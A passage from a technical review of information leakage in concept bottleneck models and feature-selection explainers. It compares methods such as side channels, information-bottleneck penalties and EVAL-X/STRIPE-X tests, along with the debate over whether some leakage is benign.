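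p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x, c₁) · … · p(c_K|x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

Once the model has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to nearly zero. A person may correct a concept that comes late in the sequence, so the model draws many sets of concept values with the corrected value fixed, and gives more weight to those in which the encoder gave that value a high probability. Correcting "scales" can then change "fur", even if "fur" comes first.

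The autoregressive model had the best concept accuracy on both datasets. Its label accuracy was the highest on the hospital records and one point below the best soft model on the bird data. When the researchers corrected concepts, its predictions improved, while the soft joint models' predictions quickly got worse.

The bird result is less reassuring than it looks. All birds of a species share the same attribute values, so an encoder that learns which combinations occur has in effect learned the list of species. The model got all the attributes right for 81.4% of birds and the species right for 81.7%, as one would expect if it recognised the species and filled in the matching attributes.

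Better concept predictions cannot help when the concept set is incomplete, as it is for cats and dogs with only "fur" and "tail". Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed binary values, z, which the model learns because they help to predict the label. One of them can come to separate cats from dogs, so "fur" and "tail" no longer have to. Training maximises

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)],

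where E is the average over values of z drawn from the image. The label predictor receives the true concepts here, so the label loss does not reward the encoder for distorting its concept predictions.

A small extra network estimates z from the concepts alone, which lets the model predict without the side channel. Comparing predictions with and without the channel gives an estimate of the completeness score:

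C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x).

This score is the share of the available label information that the concepts contain. It is 0 for telling cats from dogs with only the concepts "fur" and "tail", and 0.311/0.811, or about 0.38, for the OR task with only c1. A score of 1 means the image adds no label information beyond what the concepts contain.

When the researchers removed groups of concepts, a model with the side channel was as accurate as the soft joint model. With the side channel switched off, it was as accurate as a hard model built without one. Correcting concepts worked about as well as with the full concept set, except in bird models with only one or two groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make such interventions ineffective. The additions slow training, and a pass through the hospital data took 309 seconds, compared with 24 for a soft model. The unnamed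 values also leave part of each prediction unexplained, although a user can see how much the model depends on them.

### An information bottleneck for each concept

Rounding acts on the values after the encoder has produced them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the fault lies earlier, in what training requires of those values. Let z now stand for the number that represents one named concept c. The concept loss requires z to be sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information needed to recover c, but nothing prevents z from containing other information too. In the extreme case, z could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

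The concept loss leaves plenty of room for leakage. Many encoders compute an unbounded number and then convert it into a probability. For example, 5 becomes 0.993 and 8 becomes 0.9997. If the concept is present, the concept losses for these two values differ by less than 0.01 bits, so an encoder can use the difference between 5 and 8 to carry other information while barely affecting the loss.

A value is minimal if it contains no information about the image beyond its concept, that is, if I(Z;X|C) = 0. In the OR example, the outputs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 are sufficient for c1 because rounding them recovers it. They are not minimal, because they also contain half a bit of information about c2.

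Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on this quantity. It compares the distribution of z for a particular image, p(z|x), with its distribution over all images that have the same concept value, p(z|c):

I(Z;X|C) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z|c)].

If the two distributions are always the same, the image adds nothing and the result is zero. The difficulty is p(z|c), because computing it would mean averaging over every possible image with that concept value. A variational method replaces such a distribution with a simpler one, here called q(z|c). Adding and subtracting log q(z|c) gives

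I(Z;X|C) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c))] − E[KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping the second term can therefore only make the right-hand side larger:

I(Z;X|C) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c))].

The extra information in z cannot exceed this upper bound, which the model can compute, so training that lowers the bound limits the leak.

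The bound becomes simple with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The encoder outputs a number f(x), and the model adds random noise with a variance of 1. The researchers centre q(z|c), which has the same variance, at g(c) = 3 if the concept is present and g(c) = −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their centres, so

KL = ½ (f(x) − g(c))².

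The penalty is a squared error that pulls every image with the concept towards the same point. Up to constants, the full loss is L_Y + β·L_C + γ·Σ(f(x) − g(c))², where the sum is over the concepts and γ sets the strength of the bottleneck.

The noise matters as much as the squared error, because it ensures that a code with a small penalty carries little information. In the OR example, suppose the encoder signals c2 by shifting its output from −3 by 0.1 in one direction or the other. The divergence is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, and the shift cannot carry more information than that because the noise is much larger than the shift. With noiseless soft values, a tiny difference could carry a full bit, so raising λ could not exclude every code.

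Fixed centres also give interventions a clear meaning. In an ordinary model that passes on unbounded numbers, complete certainty corresponds to infinity, so researchers usually substitute the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training. In the minimal model, correcting a concept means setting its value to one of the centres, 3 or −3.

To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept set. They then measured how much better a classifier predicted these properties when it received the model's values as well as the true concepts. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of each property's entropy. MPI3D contains images generated from a few known factors, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

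| Model | MPI3D: extra information | MPI3D: label accuracy | CIFAR-10: extra information | CIFAR-10: label accuracy | Birds: extra information | Birds: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
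| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all the extra information, and label accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The remaining concepts barely predict the label, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from leaked information. At every strength, the penalty also removed information irrelevant to the label, such as an object's vertical position.

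The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed about a twentieth of the extra information and lowered label accuracy by 3.3 points. On the birds, it removed over a third and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. The paper says the method effectively eliminates such information, but this is true only of the artificial images. It does concede that complete removal remains difficult on varied data.

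The encoder's mistakes are a likely reason. It can fit the targets of 3 and −3 closely on training images, but it gets about 15% of the concepts wrong on new CIFAR-10 images. Which concepts it gets wrong depends on other properties of the image, so the mistakes carry information too. The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds.

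The comparison is unfair to the hard autoregressive model, because the researchers measured its values before rounding, and its label predictor never receives those values. Its 24.2% accuracy on MPI3D indicates that rounding blocked the leak. In intervention tests, correcting several concepts sometimes made the ordinary model worse. The minimal models with low and medium γ gained the most when people corrected only some concepts.

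### Penalising total information or the leakage score

Galliamov and colleagues also use an information bottleneck, but they penalise all the information that the concept values contain about the input. Their training maximises

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β·I(X;C),

where Z is a hidden layer before the concepts and C the model's concept values. The first term keeps the concepts connected to that layer, and the second rewards them for predicting the label. On the birds, label accuracy rose in every design they tested, by two points in the soft joint model, with similar concept accuracy. That model's Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0, though this is the score that also finds leakage in hard models that cannot leak.

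Compression probably did not cause the improvement. The team tried six values of β and could not tell which was best. By their estimates, some ordinary concept bottleneck models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues conclude that compression alone is not the solution and that a model should first learn what predicts the label and then discard the rest.

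Another approach is to put the leakage score itself into the loss. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise each concept by

[(I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)) / H(y)]².

The penalty is the square of the concepts-task leakage score without its cut-off at zero, so a concept value that carries too little label information is also penalised. Gradient descent needs an estimate that changes smoothly with the concept values, so the researchers estimate each distribution by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves up. They gradually increase the penalty's weight so that the concepts can form first.

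On news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while label accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0% and concept errors fell slightly. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss has no term for it. The team also replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept. This halved the concept error and cut task leakage by 30%, with almost no change in accuracy. The result supports the view that an overly simple label predictor encourages leakage.

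On 15 bird species, the full method reached 79.3% accuracy, against 66.2% for independent training, and leaked slightly less. With a larger underlying network, the accuracies were 85.3% and 72.3%, but the independent model leaked less (0.025 against 0.045), so the paper is wrong to state that its method had the least leakage in every comparison. Low leakage scores are also weak evidence when training has minimised the same quantity, and the intervention test is better evidence. On the news data, the method of Moreau and colleagues was the only one whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts.

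Some recent work leaves the extra information in place and reduces its harm. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, penalise a model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes its prediction worse.

### Restricting which concepts can affect which labels

A designer who knows how the concepts relate to the labels can build that knowledge into the network. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a graph whose arrows show which concepts may influence which other concepts and labels. They convert the graph into tables of zeros and ones that remove every connection it does not contain. In a task with pictures of clothing, for instance, the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend only on the concept "tops", so a slightly raised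 value for "shoes" cannot help separate a shirt from a pullover.

The clothing task has ten labels but only eight concepts, and a classifier given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. An ordinary joint model reached 91%, so at least 31 points came from leakage. The researchers then tested the two kinds of arrow separately, with and without a rule that makes the probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts sum to 1.

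| Connections restricted | Label accuracy without the rule | Label accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| From concepts to labels | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.4% | 57.1% |

Restricting the connections from concepts to labels removed all the surplus accuracy, even though the values remained soft. The values may still contain extra information. Three linear scores computed from one number can each be the highest over a different range, so "tops" values of 0.7, 0.85 and 1 could in principle still indicate three different garments. Surplus accuracy also cannot reveal a leak in a model whose accuracy stays below 60%.

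The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. With three seasonal concepts added to the clothing task, the restricted model was as accurate as the ordinary one, at about 92%. On the bird task, its species accuracy was 71.1%, against 73.8% for the ordinary model, but its concept accuracy was higher (85.7% against 80.9%). For incomplete concept sets, Kalampalikis and colleagues offer an optional side channel, which they switch off at random during training so that the model learns to use the concepts when it can. This raised accuracy on the original clothing task to 92.4%.

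### A one-bit feature can still be the label

Limiting how many bits a feature carries does not control which bits it carries, and a label usually needs only a few. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than eight bits, so eight of 112 hard concepts would be enough to encode the species.

The problem already appears with a single bit. Suppose the only concept in the OR task is c1 and its value is hard, so it can carry at most one bit. An encoder could output the true value of c1, or it could output 1 whenever the label is 1:

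| | Output equals c1 | Output equals the label |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input | 1 bit | 0.811 bits |
| Information about the label | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Agreement with c1 | 100% | 75% |

The copy of the label contains less information about the input and more about the label. A penalty on total information would therefore favour the copy, and so would a reward for predicting the label. The measure in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* counts only the information a soft value adds to the hard one, so by that measure the copy does not leak. But Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that both binary concepts and probabilities leak.

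Only the concept loss, which compares the feature with the annotated concept, penalises the copy. If the encoder outputs 0.1 or 0.9 before rounding, it can produce the copy by moving its output for the second case from 0.1 to just above 0.5. The concept loss then rises by about 0.21 bits and the label loss falls by 0.5 bits, so joint training favours the copy when λ is below about 2.4. A larger λ excludes the copy. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues can also exclude it, because the copy contains half a bit of information about the input beyond c1. Matching the amount of label information is less reliable. A feature named c1 that tracks c2 carries the correct 0.311 bits about the label, so the leakage penalty of Moreau and colleagues would be zero.

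Selecting the right bits therefore depends on the annotations, which can do this only if they differ from the label. In the sports example, the concept "mention of sports terminology" always matches the label, even when people annotate it correctly. An independently trained encoder will learn it, rounding will preserve it, and a reasoning graph will contain an arrow from it to "sports". The conditional information I(Z;X|C) and the leakage score are both zero. When a model generates its own features and nobody has annotated them, there isn't even a true concept to compare them with, and a short copy of the label satisfies any limit that leaves room for it.

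## The case for allowing some leakage

When the concept set is incomplete, the methods that remove leakage most thoroughly also tend to reduce accuracy the most. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this makes removing all leakage the wrong goal. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but claims that some leakage is harmless, that most real applications need it, and that researchers should control it instead of trying to eliminate it.

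Annotating every training example with concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance all the concepts that a future task will need. Label-free methods produce long lists of concepts cheaply, but the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that these lists are incomplete too, though noisy concept values could also explain it. A model that predicts labels only from an incomplete set of concepts cannot use the remaining label information in the input. Its designer must either accept the lower accuracy or let that information reach the label predictor another way. Espinosa Zarlenga chooses the second, and cites surveys in which people valued accuracy above interpretability.

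He uses "leakage" broadly, to cover both side channels and extra information inside a named value, which is harder for a reader to notice. The paper's main experiment uses a side channel.

### Sufficiency and localisation

To define benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga divides the model's representation of each concept into two parts. One part, C̄ᵢ, is what a person overwrites when correcting concept i. The other, the residual Rᵢ, stays as it was. R stands for all the residuals together, and a side channel counts as a residual that all the concepts share. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

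- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual contains all the label information that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The part that a person overwrites adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The OR task shows why both are necessary. Suppose c1 is the only named concept and the model predicts it perfectly. The value for c1 should supply 0.311 bits of information about the label, and the residual should supply the remaining 0.5 bits.

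| Residual contains | Bits the residual adds to c1 (target 0.5) | Bits c1 adds to the residual (target 0.311) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.311 |
| c2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The label y | 0.5 | 0 |

A residual that contains the label is sufficient. Only localisation rules it out, because the named concept then contributes nothing. The middle row is the paper's intended model, with the named concept in its own place and the missing concept in the residual. Taken literally, though, the second formula also excludes this model, because c1 is more informative once c2 is known. Treating the second target as a minimum would solve the problem.

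Espinosa Zarlenga considers the two conditions necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. He acknowledges that meeting them does not guarantee that corrections will help, because the label predictor may still ignore the part that a person overwrites.

### The full-intervention loss

The proposed way to obtain benign leakage is to add a term to the training loss that measures how well the model predicts the label when every concept has its true value:

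L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

The encoder processes the input as usual. Training then replaces each C̄ᵢ with the true concept, leaves the residuals unchanged, and computes the label loss. This takes one extra pass through the label predictor, and it increased the training time of a concept embedding model by about 10%. As the new term's weight grows without limit, the result approaches independent training.

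A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. After a full intervention, the label predictor receives C and R. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

Training cannot change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data. Lowering the loss therefore means raising I(Y;R|C), which cannot exceed I(Y;X|C). The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that an intervention does not change the residual.

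A loss of zero does not establish localisation, because in the OR task the loss reaches zero whether the residual contains c2 or the label. Espinosa Zarlenga relies instead on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to settle on the simpler of several solutions that fit the data. Under the full-intervention loss, the label predictor receives the true concepts in a fixed place. A model that uses them only has to store the information they lack, while a model that ignores them has to predict the concepts for the concept loss and then encode the same information again elsewhere. Using them seems simpler, so training should lead to that solution.

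The OR task gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis. Ordinary networks routinely learn to predict labels directly, so storing c2 may not be simpler than storing y.

The experimental evidence for allowing some leakage is stronger than the argument for it. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units inside an ordinary bird classifier and trained it with the full-intervention loss but no concept loss. Correcting those units improved the classifier's predictions, and each unit predicted its assigned concept, with an average AUC of 80.79%. The annotations still influenced training, because the label predictor learned to use those units as concepts, which in turn trained the encoder to make them resemble concepts.

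An earlier loss had a similar effect. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make its normal prediction and also to predict the label from the true concepts without any residual information. The model responded well to corrections even when they set the weight of the concept loss to zero.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

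The main experiment uses the 200 bird species again. Their 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size, and Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven groups at random, which left 22 concepts. He then compared two models with linear label predictors. The independent model passes only the 22 concepts to its label predictor. The hybrid model adds a side channel of 500 units without names or annotations, and is trained with the full-intervention loss.

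The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds and the independent model 47.61%, although they predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also gained more from corrections to the concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected, so the hybrid's side channel must contain label information that the 22 concepts lack.

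Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the independent model. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the full-intervention loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

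That loss also determines whether correcting the hybrid's concepts improves its predictions. Without it, corrections did not help the hybrid, joint models that pass on logits, or concept embedding models trained without random corrections. Adding it made corrections help all three. Other leaky models, including hybrids with a small side channel, responded well to correction without the loss. With all 112 concepts, even the three designs that had needed the loss improved without it, although the concept embedding models improved very little. Leakage combined with an incomplete set of concepts seems to cause the worst failures. Parisini and colleagues found that models with higher leakage scores usually behave worse under intervention, and these results suggest that training can weaken that connection.

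The full-intervention loss works best when the leaked information remains after a person corrects a concept. In a joint model without a side channel, a correction overwrites the number that contains the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga trained such models to recognise 50 kinds of animal from 9 of 85 available concepts. With the full-intervention loss, they were more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but their accuracy dropped as he began to correct concepts.

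He found similar benefits for models with side channels on three other image datasets. On one of them, which has 717 scene categories with only about 20 images each, he also tested hybrids that randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to keep the side channel from memorising the images.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The 22 concepts may identify the birds better than the independent model's 47.61% suggests. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bird and animal concepts in the same way and trains a linear classifier on the true values of those that remain. In the table, the hard bottleneck predicts the same concepts from the image, and the third model adds a 20-unit side channel.

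| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck, predicted concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concepts and side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the bird data, the missing concepts account for only about 15 points of the hard model's shortfall. The other 37 come from mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts it does have. Some of the side channel's benefit may therefore come from recognising the named concepts a second time through units that nobody can inspect, which localisation is supposed to prevent.

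The animal task better illustrates the argument from incompleteness. There, the model with a side channel scores more than 15 points higher than the classifier that receives the true concepts, so it must be using information that those concepts do not contain.

A defender of leakage could reasonably reply that the bird result is still useful, because nobody has a perfect concept encoder. Marcou and colleagues also tested a model that learns how the concepts depend on one another, and it reached only 49.0% on the birds. But if the main problem is poor concept prediction, better images or more training data might help without leakage, though they wouldn't supply a missing concept.

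### What the largest weights leave out

The hybrid's 25.7-point advantage over the independent model comes from information that no reader sees. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how much the unnamed units contribute. If each of the 22 concepts had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unnamed units a weight of 0.1, no unnamed unit would appear in the top five, yet the unnamed units' weights would add up to 50, against 22 for the concepts. The unnamed units can also take values of any size, while the concept values stay between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on an unnamed unit can have a large effect.

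A more direct test is to disable the side channel and see which predictions change. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) replaces the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the input. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a digit-addition task where the concepts were complete and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. A model can therefore rely on its side channel for information that the concepts already provide.

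Debot and Marra also trained models with a penalty on the difference between the two predictions. In a linear model that predicts from a photograph whether a person is young, many of the ten largest weights were on unnamed units without the penalty. With it, the largest weights shifted to concepts such as grey hair. Since accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, much of the original side channel was evidently unnecessary.

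Like leaky concept values, a side channel can make up for a label predictor that is too simple, even when the concepts are complete. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true, no linear rule on those concepts can compute it. The model can compute it if one unnamed unit detects "the first but not the second" and another detects the reverse.

### What counts as interpretable

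Espinosa Zarlenga answers the complaint that readers cannot see the leaked information by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts often explain their decisions only partially, and when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain the label either. If two models offer the same partial explanation, he sees no reason to choose the less accurate one.

The independent model's concepts account for everything its label predictor used, even though they do not explain everything about birds. If the model makes a mistake, a reader can trace it to a wrong concept or a wrong weight. The hybrid's mistake may come from one of its 500 unnamed units, and a reader cannot tell from the concepts when this has happened. Whether being able to trace mistakes matters more than 25.7 points of accuracy depends on the use. Someone identifying birds would probably take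 the accuracy, while an auditor who must establish why a model refused a loan might not.

He also replies that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word, so nobody can test the claim. By the usual measures, such as concept accuracy, response to corrections and the pattern of weights, his hybrid does about as well as the independent model or better. The complaint is reasonable for much of the literature, but Debot and Marra offer a testable definition. They call a model functionally interpretable if people can follow the rule that leads from its features to the label, and representation-interpretable if everything the rule uses has a meaning people understand. A linear model whose side channel contains the label passes the first test and fails the second. So does Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, to a degree that their score could measure. Debot and Marra also warn that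 a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel carries a lot of label information.

His defence leaves out shortcuts, which he treats as a general problem of neural networks. That separates the research questions sensibly, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to add a side channel, because a shortcut is harder to notice in an unnamed unit than in a named concept.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

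Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still get much worse when someone corrects its predicted concepts. In a version of their example with small numbers, the label is C + 3U, where C is a named concept, U is a missing one, and both are 0 or 1. The residual stores Z, which is 1 when exactly one of U and the predicted concept Ĉ is 1, so the label predictor can recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ.

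Suppose C and U are both 1, which makes the label 4, but the encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0. Then Z is 1. The label predictor correctly recovers U = 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, Z is still 1, so the comparison gives U = 0 and the output becomes 1, which is off by 3. Replacing the 3 in the rule with a larger number can make the error after correction arbitrarily large.

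Localisation holds exactly here because, once Z is known, Ĉ adds one bit of information about the label, the same amount that C carries alone. The condition compares only amounts, so it is met even though the bit that Ĉ adds identifies U. The full-intervention loss would discourage this particular code, because Z no longer reveals U reliably when the label predictor receives the true C. Storing U directly would bring the loss to zero.

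That loss measures only how the model does after someone has corrected every concept, but in practice people correct a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the full-intervention loss, the average label loss was slightly lower after all 50 corrections than before any, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each harmful correction reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

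The harm was common but small. The researchers counted any rise in average loss above 10⁻⁸ as harm. The largest rise they found for each concept set averaged 0.0054, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.9 to about 0.895. Averages over many photographs can hide larger harm to individual ones, but these results do not suggest that partial corrections generally ruin a model trained with the full-intervention loss. Harm increased as the concept sets became less complete, which is a problem for the defence of leakage because incomplete sets are the reason for allowing it.

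Marcou and colleagues' model deals with the cause more directly, by changing the residual when someone corrects a concept. It learns, for each image, how errors in the concepts and the unnamed units vary together. If a correction raises the value for "black wings", the units that tend to rise with it rise too. With the full-intervention loss and every concept corrected, the model exceeded 90% accuracy on the incomplete bird task, more than the true concepts alone allow. With 500 unnamed units and without that loss, its accuracy barely changed under correction, so updating the residual was not enough by itself.

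### Common ground

The two sides agree on several points. Almudévar and colleagues want each value to contain only its concept, but they also say that real concept sets rarely determine the label. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow, but exempt side channels, which in their view can exceed that limit "legitimately". Havasi and colleagues had already combined hard concepts with a side channel in 2022. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that uncontrolled leakage can make a model ignore corrections. His localisation condition has much the same aim as the strict view, that correcting a concept should change only that concept.

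Most people on both sides could accept a model whose named values contain no leaked information and whose remaining information goes through a separate side channel, if its developers report how often that channel changes the prediction. They would still disagree about how often it can do so before the concepts no longer explain the prediction.

Both sides also take the named concepts as given. The sports classifier that uses only "mention of sports terminology" has no leakage by the strict definition and meets both conditions for benign leakage exactly, because the input adds nothing to the prediction beyond that concept.

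## Selected inputs and written rationales that give away the answer

A concept encoder computes its concept values, so it can distort them. A selector instead picks a few parts of each input, such as words in a review or pixels in a photograph, and passes them unchanged to a label predictor that receives nothing else. But the selector processes the whole input before it picks, so its choice of parts can still reveal the label to the predictor.

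Suppose a model sorts pictures into two equally common classes, and positions 1 and 2 are corner pixels that are black in every picture. The selector works out the class from the whole picture, then shows position 1 for class 0 and position 2 for class 1.

| Class | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | black | hidden |
| 1 | hidden | black |

The label predictor can get every picture right because the position of the selected corner carries one full bit about the class, even though its value, "black", carries no information. A person who looks at the selection learns only that a corner is black and does not see the evidence that the selector used.

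Rounding cannot help here, because a selection is already a string of zeros and ones. A strict limit on the selection's size cannot help either. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Researchers concerned about this want to keep the selector, or whatever else produces an explanation, from passing the answer to the model that takes the explanation as input.

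### Testing selections with random masks

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that joint training rewards such codes. The selectors they studied learn together with a label predictor, q, to maximise

E[log q(y | m(x,s)) − λR(s)],

where s marks the selected features, m(x,s) is the input with everything else masked, and R grows with the number of features selected. They proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per case. One position is enough to name the class, and any further feature adds to the penalty. The penalty is there to keep explanations short, but it makes the code more attractive than honest evidence whenever the evidence takes more than one feature.

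L2X, a selector from 2018, came close to this solution on MNIST. It picked a single pixel per image, and its label predictor predicted the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate label predictor trained on random selections in which each feature has a 50% chance of appearing, whatever the input. These selections carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. With enough training, it approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the values in the selected set S. Researchers then test EVAL-X on the selector's choices. If its accuracy is much lower than the original label predictor's, this suggests that the original was relying on a code. Retraining a label predictor on the selector's choices would not be a valid test, because the new predictor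 could also learn the code.

REAL-X, from the same paper, uses this idea during training. Its label predictor learns only from random selections of features, and its selector learns to pick features that help that predictor. Independent training protects concept models in a similar way.

The table compares REAL-X with three jointly trained selectors: L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a joint version of REAL-X that the researchers built as a control. The last column comes from a separate test in which two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 chest x-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart.

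| Method | Digits: own accuracy | Digits: EVAL-X accuracy | X-rays: average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to chance, as it should when the only evidence is one pixel. But EVAL-X is trained on random selections that contain about 392 of the 784 pixels, so it gets practically no training on single pixels, and its scores for very short selections are extrapolations.

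### Evidence picked to fit the answer

REAL-X keeps the label predictor from learning a code, but the selector still reads the whole input, so it can pick whatever evidence points to the answer it has computed. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. A selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c.

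Medical data can have the same structure. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal in a patient with chest pain, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest x-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows only the relevant image hides the troponin result that determined the choice.

In the coin example, a label predictor trained with the selector can infer c from which coin it receives, so it is right 90% of the time. Knowing only the value of a would allow 70% accuracy, since a affects the label in only half the cases. EVAL-X therefore predicts with 70% confidence that the label equals a, but it is right 90% of the time because the selector shows a only when a affects the label. This matches the accuracy with the whole input, so checking accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

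Log loss, which also takes confidence into account, does reveal a difference:

| Selection | EVAL-X log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | 0.47 |
| Only the coin that matters | 0.64 |
| Always a | 0.88 |

The selection that includes c gets the best score. But if the selector may show only one coin, EVAL-X scores the misleading selection higher than always showing a. Puli and colleagues therefore call EVAL-X a weak detector. They prove that an explanation with the best possible score never encodes the label, but a limit on the selection's size can make that score unattainable.

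Their definition of encoding uses an indicator E_v, which is 1 when the selector picks exactly the set of features v, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, y and E_v are still dependent once the values x_v are known. In the coin example, the probability of label 1 is 0.7 given only that a = 1, and 0.9 given also that the selector chose to show a.

STRIPE-X, their stronger test, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

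STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·E[I(E_v;y | x_v)].

The penalty is the information the choice adds to the values, 0.147 bits in the coin example. With α at 20, the setting they used, the selection's score falls from −0.64 to −3.57. A selection that does not encode cannot score below −1 here, because its values predict the label at least as well as the label's overall frequency does, so −3.57 is a clear sign of encoding. The test still depends on good estimates of these probabilities, and a large α magnifies estimation errors.

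The researchers then tested REAL-X on composite images in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs decides the label. When REAL-X could show only one of the four patches, for every image it showed the photograph that decided the label and hid the colour. The size limit seems to explain this. In the 2021 experiments, REAL-X could select more features, and it always included the feature that, like the colour here, determined which other features decided the label. Jointly trained selectors included that feature in 24% to 62% of cases.

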